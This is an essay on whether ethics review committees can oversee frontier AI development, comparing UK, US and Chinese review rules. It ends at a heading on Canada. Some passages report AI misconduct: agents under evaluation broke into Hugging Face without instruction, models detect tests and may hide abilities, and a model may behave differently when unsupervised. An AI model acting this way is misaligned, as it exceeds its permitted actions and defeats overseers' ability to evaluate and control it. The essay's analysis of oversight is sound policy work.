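# Can institutional ethics review committees oversee frontier AI research?

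## What ethics committees do and what overseeing frontier AI would require

An ethics review committee is a panel, usually set up by the institution doing the research, that approves, amends or refuses a project on ethical grounds. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, a research ethics board (REB) in Canada, and a research ethics committee in Britain and many other European countries. Most of these panels exist to protect people who take part in studies, such as patients in a drug trial. China also requires them for AI work, which raises the question of whether they could oversee research on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

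Committees review projects in advance because researchers once abused the people they studied, and an injury to a participant can't be undone once the research has begun. Someone other than the researcher should therefore read the plan first. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out a code that made voluntary consent essential but did not provide for review by a committee. In Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service began following several hundred Black men with syphilis in 1932 without telling them their diagnosis, and it withheld penicillin even after the drug became the standard treatment. The study ended only after a press report exposed it in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal health research grants and created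 a commission to set out ethical principles. US agencies must still follow the principles in the commission's 1979 Belmont Report when they decide what the rules cover.

### One review from start to finish

Britain's health service publishes a detailed procedure for its research ethics committees. These committees are slightly unusual because national bodies appoint their members, rather than the hospital or university doing the research. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a project that needs review cannot start without a favourable opinion.

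The researcher submits an application form with the study documents, and staff check that the application is valid. One or two committee members then read it closely, and the committee asks whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and inconveniences to participants. The Health Research Authority, which runs the committees in England, tells applicants to expect questions about the study's scientific value, how the team will recruit participants, what it will tell them before they consent, and whether it is qualified. The committee relies on the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study, to have had experts review the science. Members also take the information in the application on trust.

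The full committee meets by video ten times a year. Seven to 15 volunteers attend: doctors, nurses and statisticians alongside lay members such as teachers, solicitors and clergy. They discuss the application, speak to the applicant for five to 20 minutes, and then discuss it again. If they lack the expertise to assess it, they can consult a specialist referee. American institutional review boards (IRBs) work similarly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A project needs approval from a majority of the members present. Outside specialists may advise the board but may not vote.

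British applicants normally receive the committee's opinion by email within ten working days. It may be favourable, with standard or additional conditions, or unfavourable. It may also be provisional, while the committee waits for more information or for a referee. An IRB can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a project that the board has not approved.

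Follow-up is lighter. According to the Health Research Authority's *Safety and progress reports (other research) procedural table*, which covers research other than drug trials, investigators must report a serious and unexpected harm caused by the study within 15 days, urgent safety measures within seven days, and final results in a report within a year of the study's end. The Health Research Authority (2024) dropped annual progress reports to reduce the burden on researchers, who must still submit any change that materially affects the ethics of the project. A committee can reconsider its opinion when it receives new information, but it may then have to ask another authority to enforce the change. An IRB can do more. It reviews many of the riskier studies at least once a year, may send someone to observe the research, and can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm to participants.

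All of this suits a project with a written protocol, identifiable participants and a clear starting date, but frontier AI research often has none of these.

### How a frontier model comes into being

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and developers move back and forth between them. The table below regroups the stages and gives separate rows to capability evaluation (testing whether a model can perform a dangerous or otherwise significant task) and use of the model inside the company, because both matter for oversight. The right-hand column lists points where a committee could in principle step in.

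| Stage | What the developer does | Where a committee could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gathers and filters data, then trains a base model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | Before the run, on its purpose, data and security |
| Further training | Refines the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs, testing as it goes | Before the work begins, or when a test result crosses an agreed line |
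| Capability evaluation | Measures what the model can do, including dangerous tasks | On the choice of tests, and again on the results |
| Use inside the company | Puts the model to work for staff, for example on code or AI research | Before first use, on access and monitoring |
| Release | Offers the model to customers, or publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download | Before launch, with power to limit or refuse it |
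| After release | Watches how people use the model and updates it | After an incident or a major update |

A committee has the most opportunity to prevent harm before a training run starts, but that is also when it has the least information. A plan for the run can specify the data, the chips and the budget, but not everything the finished model will be able to do, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. By the time anyone can test the model, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and it is much harder for the committee to say no.

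Further training poses a different problem because it has no fixed protocol for a committee to approve. Developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results satisfy them. A committee that met ten times a year would see a few versions of a model that changes between meetings.

Capability evaluations supply evidence that a training plan lacks, and companies have built their safety policies around them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying capability levels that could pose severe risks. But a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may draw more out of it later. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real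 use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

Companies also use models internally before the public sees them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the governance of this "internal deployment" as apparently absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found limited external oversight, at a time when developers were increasingly using such models to automate AI research. New laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require periodic private reports. Outsiders otherwise have little information. Users notice and complain when a released product goes wrong, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent public pressure on internal use.

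A committee that reviewed only releases would therefore miss risks that arise during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. Release should still be a separate decision, especially when a developer publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

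### Capability risk, misuse risk and harm to participants

Capability risk is the danger that comes from what a model can do, including what its makers did not intend. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of further training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first was preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The second was that OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company, and the model did not have to be on sale to cause damage.

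Misuse risk is the danger that people will use a model or a published result to do harm. The standard example is a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. OpenAI places a model in the second of its three tiers for such weapons if the model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. Misuse risk depends on a model's capability, who can access it, and how well its safeguards hold. A model that only ten vetted employees can use presents much less misuse risk than the same model with its weights on the internet. The same test result can therefore justify internal use but rule out release.

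Harm to research participants is separate from the harm a model could do to other people. Suppose a company recruits volunteers to test whether its model helps beginners through difficult laboratory work. An ordinary ethics committee would ask whether the volunteers had given informed consent, whether the laboratory was safe and whether the company would keep their data private. The company could satisfy the committee on every point, and the study could still show that the model is dangerous to everyone else. If the company instead tests the model's hacking skills on a network of its own computers, there may be no participants. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples. That definition alone puts much frontier research outside an IRB's remit.

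### Four tasks of oversight

To oversee research, a body has to see the project, judge its risk, be able to stop it, and monitor it after approval. It may be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

An overseer needs to learn that a project exists while there is still time to change it. In ordinary ethics review, researchers are responsible for telling the committee, and funding rules help enforce this. For research covered by the US rules, a federal agency provides support only after the institution certifies that an IRB has approved the study. An overseer of frontier AI would need to know about large training runs and internal uses as well as product launches, but a company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose if it doesn't disclose them.

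Ethics committees next judge risk by estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, using documents and a short conversation. They do not always agree, even about the kinds of research they usually review. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found wide variation in how IRBs interpret the same regulations and reason about ethical problems. For a frontier model, the central evidence is technical. Someone has to choose the tests, get the best performance out of the model, notice if it behaves differently because it is being tested, and check whether the safeguards work. A panel that takes the information it receives on trust would rely on the developer to do all of this.

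Stopping a project requires authority that the developer cannot override. An IRB has that authority over the research it reviews, since the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal. Arrangements inside AI companies can be weaker. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, senior leadership may accept or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. The pause in August is good evidence that a developer can halt its own work for a while, but not that anyone else could have made it do so.

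The two kinds of research probably differ most in the monitoring they need after approval. A drug stays the same during a trial, and a committee can reasonably wait for someone to report an injury. A model, however, acquires new tools, training and users, any of which can change the risk the committee accepted. OpenAI therefore allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life and records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. An outside overseer would need to know when those conditions change and have the power to reopen its decision.

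There are three main proposals for who should do this work. Some would extend the role of ethics committees, which can already refuse clinical trials, so that they could also refuse training runs and releases. Others would rely instead on technical evaluators and regulators, because both can test a model directly and regulators can also legally enforce their decisions. A compromise would have specialists measure what the model can do and a committee use that evidence to decide whether the project should go ahead.

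## China's mandatory ethics committees for AI

China gives ethics review committees a wider role in AI than most other countries do. A Chinese company may need a committee's approval for an AI project that could threaten people's health, public order or the environment, even if the project involves no research participants. The committee can refuse a project, or later suspend or end one it has approved. These powers come from two sets of trial rules, neither of which mentions frontier models. How far the powers extend to frontier research depends on the rules' wording and how officials apply it.

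### Two layers of rules

The 2023 Measures cover every field of research. Ten bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued them in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. The other bodies included the ministries responsible for education, industry, agriculture and health, three national academies, and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. The science ministry's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023) records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body.

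China's 2023 Measures require ethics review of research on people, including work that uses only their samples or data, and of research on laboratory animals. They also cover work that directly involves neither but may create ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. AI projects without participants fall under this last category. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, 2025), an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research enters ethically sensitive areas. The Measures do not define "sensitive".

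The 2026 AI Measures add AI-specific detail to the 2023 Measures. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued them on 20 March 2026 with immediate effect, but the ministry announced them publicly only on 3 April, through the state news agency Xinhua in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They apply to AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks. The list of risks is nearly the same as in 2023, with human dignity added. The 2023 Measures still apply to matters the new ones don't cover, such as the number of committee members and the voting rule.

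It is not entirely clear how many organisations must have a committee. The Chinese text of the final rules, reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics newsletter *Qingfeng Wuyu* (2026), tells organisations to set up committees in line with the 2023 rule, which applies only to sensitive research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, describes committees more broadly as compulsory for every university, research institution and company that develops AI. The final text is still stricter than the August 2025 draft, which required committees only at organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", as translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

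The science ministry coordinates supervision across all fields, and the industry ministry leads on AI. Other ministries supervise their own sectors, and provincial departments supervise their own regions. Day to day, the organisation doing the research is responsible for reviewing it.

### An application from start to finish

When a company plans to develop a new AI model, the project leader first assesses the ethical risks, using a method the company's own ethics committee drew up. If the assessment finds risks of the kinds the rules cover, the leader must apply for review and get approval before starting. Otherwise, the committee may never see the project.

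The application includes a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical and research integrity rules. The plan covers the project's purpose, staff, funding, data sources and testing methods, and explains how the algorithms will work. It also describes the expected products and their likely users. The risk assessment must come with an emergency plan and measures to monitor and control the risks. A British committee would expect much less technical material for a study of patients.

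The committee must have at least seven members, of different genders, and some must come from outside the organisation. A committee that reviews AI must include experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation must provide staff, offices and money, and take effective measures to protect the committee's independence. Members serve terms of up to five years and must withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest.

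If a company has no ethics committee, or its committee can't handle the review, it goes to a service center. Provincial authorities and national ministries may set up these centers within existing organisations, and each center must employ full-time staff able to review AI projects. A center may also offer training and advice, and it may carry out the second review that some projects need, unless it also did the first. The 2025 draft didn't prohibit this, so a center could have reviewed its own decision.

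The committee chooses an ordinary, simplified or emergency procedure after it accepts an application. An ordinary review takes place at a meeting, in person or online, with at least five members present. Outside experts with no direct interest in the project may advise but not vote. A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, or four members at a meeting of five, while an American IRB needs only a simple majority.

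The 2026 AI Measures give the members six matters to consider:

- Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against discrimination and exploitation by algorithms.
- Control and trustworthiness: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can direct it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
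- Transparency: whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective methods to make it easier to explain.
- Accountability: whether logs record enough about each stage to trace a problem, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team adequately protects private data when it collects, stores and uses them.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it or ask for changes. It can extend the limit for complicated cases if it gives a new date. When it asks for changes, it reviews the project again after they are made, so a developer can't treat the request as conditional approval. Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which leaves out the second review specified in the Chinese phrase.

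An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee or service center that made it. If the grounds are good enough, the committee or center must make a new decision within seven working days. The rules give outsiders no similar way to appeal an approval, although anyone may report a suspected violation to the organisation or the authorities.

After approval, the project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must review the project at least once a year in most cases. It checks whether the team has followed the plan and whether safeguards are in place, and it can suspend or end the work. Its formal powers are greater than those of a British committee. But a company may release several models between annual reviews, so oversight depends heavily on the project leader reporting changes in risk.

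The committee can use a simplified review, which needs only two members, if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team wants to make a minor change that does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, or if the review is a follow-up on a project without major adjustments. If the simplified review produces a negative opinion, a doubt or a disagreement, the case returns to the ordinary procedure. The rules do not define how large a change can be and still count as minor. Another round of training on the same data might look minor but give the model a new ability.

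Emergency review normally takes no more than 72 hours. If the project also needs a second review by government-organised experts, the committee's review should take no more than 36 hours. The procedure is for public emergencies, such as an epidemic, so pressure to release a product before a competitor would not qualify. The 2023 Measures also forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

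### Expert re-examination and the Article 26 exemption

Three kinds of AI development need this second review, called expert re-examination:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect human behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

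All three come from the 2023 Measures' list of seven activities. The other four are biological or medical and include research that alters the genes of human embryos, the kind of work that made the scientist He Jiankui notorious in 2018. Officials may update the AI list at any time, but the 2026 version adds nothing to the AI items from 2023.

An organization's own ethics committee or a service center reviews a listed project first. If it approves the project, the organization applies for re-examination. State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry. All other organizations apply to the province, which would include a private AI company, however advanced its models. The ministry or province may have a service center run the re-examination.

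The panel has at least five members, including senior specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that approved the project cannot serve on it. The panel examines whether that committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, and it can call in the committee and the researchers to explain. It must also consider the needs of technological development and China's own circumstances. Approval requires votes from two-thirds of the panel's experts, with absent experts counted in the total. The authorities normally reply within 30 days, and the original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. That committee must follow up a listed project at least every six months, and the project must go through both reviews again after a major change in risk.

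In many ways this panel is the strongest part of the Chinese system, because the company doesn't choose its members. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures exempts some projects from this expert re-examination. According to the Chinese text, the project must already be subject to registration, filing, administrative approval or a similar control. The article's examples of areas with such controls are deep synthesis (AI-made images, sound and video), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. The control must also make compliance with ethical requirements a condition of approval or part of what regulators supervise. Even when a project is exempt, the company's own committee must still carry out the first review.

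Translators disagree about whether "and" or "or" should join "condition of approval" and "regulatory content". The Chinese text has only a list comma between them, which Geopolitechs renders as "or". CSET used "and" in the corresponding article of the 2025 draft. The choice could matter a lot, because filing a product with a regulator is not the same as getting approval for it. If both parts are necessary, a company that has only filed its product may not qualify, whereas with "or" it qualifies as long as the regulator's supervision covers ethics.

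The industry ministry's *Strengthening AI Ethics Governance* (2026), a set of questions and answers about the new rules, repeats the exemption and presents it as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It does not identify any filing or registration that meets the test. The exemption is nevertheless broader than in 2023, when it named only administrative approval. It now also names registration and filing, which are usually lighter controls.

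The exemption could let many of China's best-known models avoid expert re-examination altogether. Developing a widely used chatbot probably belongs on the list for re-examination, because the chatbot can influence opinion. But a public chatbot is also a generative AI service, one of the areas that Article 26 names, so its developer can skip re-examination if the controls on that service cover ethics. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would support an exemption, although the 2026 AI Measures themselves contain no such requirement.

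The exemption would also delay outside scrutiny. Expert re-examination comes before development, because carrying out a listed project without it is a violation. Controls on a public service usually apply after the model exists, when the company is preparing to offer it.

China's rules for generative AI services are aimed at services for the public, so a company may have nothing to file for a model that only its staff can use. Article 26 would then offer no exemption, and the expert panel would have to review the project if it was on the list. But an internal agent that writes code may not be on the list. It does not obviously mobilise public opinion, and lawyers could dispute whether it makes autonomous decisions in a situation that involves safety risks. The company's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list, and if it decides that this one doesn't, no outside expert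 has to review it. China's rules may therefore be weakest for the internal use of powerful models, which is also poorly covered elsewhere.

### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

The review criteria are broad enough for a determined committee to ask about almost any danger, but a cautious or busy committee could follow them closely without ever asking about the most serious dangers. The table compares the criteria and the re-examination list with three examples.

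| Risk | Closest criterion | Does the project need expert re-examination? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: a model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software | The system must withstand interference, which concerns attacks on the model more than attacks by it | The list does not mention hacking. The project might count as an autonomous system in a situation that involves safety risks |
| Biological: a model helps a novice make a weapon | The project's benefits must justify its risks | The list does not mention weapons. A chatbot might be on it because of its influence on opinion |
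| Loss of control: a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it | Users must be able to direct the system and intervene, and the team needs monitoring and emergency plans | Yes, if the system is highly autonomous and the situation involves risks to safety or health. Otherwise it is unclear |

Biological risk shows the problem most clearly. The rules apply to projects that may endanger life and health, so they probably cover a model that could help someone make a weapon. A committee could also decide that no benefit justifies the risk. However, the rules do not require it to check for this ability. The 2023 Measures do require expert re-examination for some biological research, such as creating new species that could seriously affect human health, but those entries cover laboratory work and not a language model that could help a stranger do similar work.

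Unlike the safety frameworks of Google and OpenAI, the rules also set no capability level at which stricter requirements begin. They don't set a threshold for the computing power used in training, or require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Applicants have to describe their testing methods, and a committee could choose to reject a plan with no test of hacking or biological knowledge, but another committee could approve the same plan.

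The 2025 draft required applicants to assess risks from "the intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final text refers only to risks from its expected application. Applicants can still include misuse, because the wording does not limit the assessment to the examples it gives. But a company that considers only its intended customers now has a better argument that it has done enough. This is a significant loss, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not the ones its developer has in mind. The ministry did not explain the change in its questions and answers.

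Loss of control is covered better, and Chinese officials have clearly thought about it. *AI Ethics Risks and Governance* (2025), a study by the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, lists it among five kinds of ethical risk from AI. The criterion on control is whether users can intervene in a system's basic operations. That is sensible for a product, but it does not address a model that behaves well under supervision and differently without it. A committee would need technical tests to detect such a model.

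New guidelines for robots are more specific. The science ministry published them on 30 November 2026, and China Ningbo Net's *China Issues Ethics Guidelines for Intelligent Robot Development* (2026) summarises their main points. Developers must keep robots under effective human supervision, with a way for people to take over and to pause or stop them. For highly autonomous robots that keep learning, developers must also pay attention to whether the learning weakens supervision. They must set out which decisions a robot may take alone and when a person must confirm. These guidelines are for robots, but the same safeguards would make sense for AI agents that work only on computers.

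### Registration and penalties

An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, with details of its members and rules. It must also register each listed project within 30 days of approval, including the project's plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work and the progress of its listed projects. Article 26 waives expert re-examination but not registration, so a public chatbot exempt from re-examination should still appear on the platform if its development is on the list.

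This gives the government information about high-risk work that many other governments lack. But projects outside the list do not need individual registration, and the committee that classifies a project belongs to the organisation that wants to carry it out. If the committee wrongly classifies a project as outside the list, the platform will have no record that could reveal the mistake.

Penalties come mostly from other laws. The 2026 AI Measures set no fines and refer violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2025 draft named only the law on scientific progress. The 2023 Measures list the main offences: starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and obstructing a review. Committee members can also be punished if they help falsify an application, show favouritism or neglect their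 duties. Serious cases may lead to civil or criminal liability.

The organisation itself is the first to investigate a suspected violation. If the organisation or its leaders are the suspects, the next authority up investigates, or the provincial science department if there is no such authority. This could work when a researcher hides a project from the company. It is less convincing when the company also wants the project, because somebody has to report the company before a higher authority can act.

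### What is known about the system in practice

Evidence from the first months of the 2023 Measures suggests that many companies were not ready for them. *Current Situation, Challenges, and Countermeasures* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports a survey of 313 Chinese institutions conducted between May and July 2024. All 53 medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 87% of universities and 78% of research institutes, but only 17 of the 89 companies (19%) had one. Thirteen of those 17 committees had fewer than the required seven members, so four of the 89 companies had a committee of legal size.

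Xia and colleagues surveyed institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and health research, almost two years before the AI rules appeared, so their figures don't measure AI companies today. Some of the companies may not have needed a committee under the rule on sensitive research. But a company with a government grant for medical research should know more about ethics review than a typical software firm, so the low figure is hard to dismiss. Of the companies surveyed, 67 said they had a system for monitoring ethical risks, so many of them believed they could monitor these risks without a committee.

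Chinese scholars have been frank about the system's weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *Interpretation and Implementation Reflection*, support the 2023 Measures and consider expert re-examination their most important innovation. They also report that some committees stamp grant applications without a proper review because funding deadlines leave no time for one. Zhou, Sun and Zhou found that some companies outside medicine had set up committees, but that ethics review was almost non-existent in AI and other new fields. Some organisations knew they should have a committee and deliberately avoided creating one.

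Zhou and colleagues also doubt that the authorities will find the projects that need expert re-examination. They think it is unrealistic to rely on self-reporting, since researchers may deliberately avoid review and institutions may report late or not at all. They expect different panels to apply different standards, so one might allow a risky project while another blocks a safe one. Their remedies include more detailed guidance, stronger supervision and heavier punishment. They also suggest regional committees for small organisations, similar to the service centers that the government introduced two years later.

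Committees' expertise remains a concern. Zhang (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, quotes the medical ethicist Liu Junrong, who finds that in medicine the ability of committees varies widely between institutions, and wants them to bring in independent advisers when their members do not know a field. Lack of expertise is likely to be a bigger problem for a committee with a very wide remit. The charter that the University of Science and Technology of China's Suzhou institute (2026) issued in April makes one committee responsible for biomedical experiments, animal research, clinical trials, AI, agriculture and the environment. Few committees of this size could include someone able to judge a test of a model's hacking skills.

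The government has begun to address the shortage of expertise. On 27 November 2026 it established a national science and technology ethics society at Fudan University in Shanghai, as a 2022 directive had called for. According to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), the society's first president is the computer scientist Mei Hong, and it will work on ethical standards, professional advice and training. The society could help committees become more competent and consistent, but its announced tasks do not include approving or stopping projects.

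The industry ministry has also tested the AI rules in selected cities. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported the plan in May and cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the risks behind it. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that already had national zones for AI innovation, and each province could nominate one or two cities. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the targets. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-examinations and use what they learned to help update the list of high-risk activities. The pilot was also meant to produce more than five standards and a database of ethical risk cases. The ministry would check progress every month, and the cities would submit final reports. Cities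 that did well could expect publicity and funding.

Three re-examinations in six months would be enough to find out whether the forms and deadlines work, but not to learn much about how panels handle difficult cases, particularly if none of the projects involved a frontier model. How much can be learned also depends on which projects the provinces chose and whether any panel disagreed with the committee that first reviewed the project.

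In the latest official news of the pilot, the industry ministry confirmed at a press conference on 26 August that reviews were under way in several cities. *Industry Ministry Organising AI Ethics Reviews in Several Cities* (Jiang, 2026) reports no results from them. The pilot ended only days ago, so the lack of a final report is unsurprising. It is more telling that, three years after the 2023 Measures came into force, there seems to be no public count of registered AI committees and no published case of a committee or panel refusing an AI project. Refusals may have happened in private, and committees may have persuaded developers to change or drop dangerous plans. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), calls the new rules an important improvement to China's system. That is a fair description of the text, but no public case yet shows a committee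 using the rules to stop a powerful model.

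## What review boards in other countries may consider

Chinese ethics committees may refuse an AI project because of what it could do to people outside the laboratory. Review boards elsewhere rarely can, because most AI projects never reach them and their rules limit which harms they may consider. The rules also vary by country. Suppose researchers ask volunteers to plan a dangerous task at a computer, with and without a chatbot's help. The study would need a board's approval at a Canadian university but might be exempt at an American one. A company in either country might not need a board's approval.

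### Who the US rules cover

American IRBs apply the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The revised version took effect in July 2018. It covers only research on human subjects that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the federal health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A university that studies chatbot users with a federal grant therefore needs its IRB's approval, unless the study is exempt. A company that runs the same study with its own money usually doesn't.

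Some privately funded studies still go through IRB review. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for clinical tests of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and these can apply to a company that tests a diagnostic AI on patients. Many universities send all their research on people to an IRB as a matter of policy. A company can also hire a commercial board, for instance when a journal requires proof of review. None of these routes covers a training run that has no participants.

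US federal agencies could require ethics review of some AI research without a new law. The Common Rule lets the head of an agency apply some or all of its requirements to other research that the agency conducts, supports or regulates. A department that pays for AI training could insist on IRB approval first. It would probably have to write new criteria, since the existing ones are about harm to subjects. It still couldn't require review of a model that a company trains privately and that no agency regulates.

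### Why most model training never reaches an IRB

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes development, testing and evaluation, so it could cover a good deal of AI work. A laboratory that trains a series of models to learn how their abilities grow with size is probably doing research. A company that is only improving a product has a better argument that its work isn't research. The definition excludes work that an agency authorises as an operation in support of intelligence, defence or homeland security, which could matter for a model that finds software flaws.

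A training run usually has no human subjects under US rules, even though the training data contain so much about living people. Someone can become a subject without meeting a researcher if the researcher uses private information that identifies them. But a public blog post isn't private information as the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines it. The definition covers information about behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, and details they gave for a particular purpose and reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record.

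Researchers may reuse identifiable information without IRB review if it is publicly available. They may also reuse private information without review if they record it in a way that hides people's identities and they neither contact those people nor try to identify them again. A developer could rely on this second exemption to use old hospital scans with the names removed.

The Common Rule's definition of "identifiable" may change. Agencies must re-examine it at least every four years and consult experts on whether new analytic techniques can identify people from data that once seemed anonymous. A language model that could work out who wrote an unsigned post would be an obvious candidate for that review. Under a broader definition, IRBs would review more training data to protect the privacy of the people in it, but the model's other abilities would remain outside their review.

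### AI studies that do reach an IRB

IRBs mostly review AI when researchers test it on people. In a typical experiment, volunteers might talk to a chatbot and then report whether their political opinions have changed.

Such a study involves human subjects but may still be exempt. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on consenting adults that are brief, painless, harmless and unlikely to do lasting damage or cause offence. Its examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. The researchers must also protect the subjects' identities, show that disclosing their answers wouldn't harm them, or have an IRB check the privacy arrangements. If the volunteers think they are talking to a person, the exemption applies only if they agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them.

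A study that isn't exempt may still get a light review. The chair or one experienced member can approve some kinds of research that involve no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or a routine examination. That reviewer can't refuse a study, because a refusal requires the full procedure.

Clinical AI gets more attention. If a hospital lets a model recommend insulin doses, a bad recommendation could injure a patient. An IRB is well suited to asking whether a doctor will check each dose and when the trial should stop, which is close to the work boards were set up to do.

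Tests of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, often called uplift studies, are the most relevant to misuse risk. Volunteers may handle laboratory equipment or only write plans at a desk. Laboratory work would be hard to fit under the exemption for harmless behavioural interventions, but a desk study could qualify because the exemption depends on what happens to the volunteers, who may face little risk. An experiment on whether a chatbot helps novices plan a biological attack could therefore avoid full IRB review if the novices only write plans.

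### Long-range effects

When a study gets a full review, the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal code, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The only example in the text is the possible effect of research on public policy.

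There is a good case for this limit. Without it, a board that disliked a study of welfare payments could reject it because politicians might use the findings to cut the payments. The five or six people on a university's board are also unlikely to predict well how society will use a discovery, and researchers would have little defence against a board that predicted the worst.

But the same paragraph lets the board count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. In an uplift study, the board can count the discovery that a model helps novices make a weapon, since that finding could lead to better safeguards. It should not also weigh the chance that someone will use the published finding to make a weapon. This imbalance does little damage in most social science, but it leaves out the main danger of dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also cause serious harm.

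The exclusion does not cover every harm to outsiders. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during an experiment, the damage would be immediate and would not depend on anyone applying the study's findings. The board would still have little basis for considering that risk, because its approval criteria refer to risks "to subjects". The rules address outsiders more clearly after something has gone wrong, because the institution must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others" to both the board and the federal agency. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July would fit that description, but only if it happened in a study covered by the Common Rule.

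American officials have noticed the gap in protection for people who are not research subjects. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* covers people whom a study puts at risk but who do not meet the definition of a human subject, who can include the research team, other staff at the site and the surrounding community. HHS's *Revised Common Rule Resources* also lists department workshops on third-party risks in 2021 and on human research with AI in 2024, though workshops can't change what a board must find before it approves a study.

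An institution can still consider wider harms through another body. The institution's officials may review and reject a project that the IRB has approved. Stanford has created a separate review of harms to society, which makes more sense than asking an IRB to ignore its instructions.

### Canada's wider definition of risk

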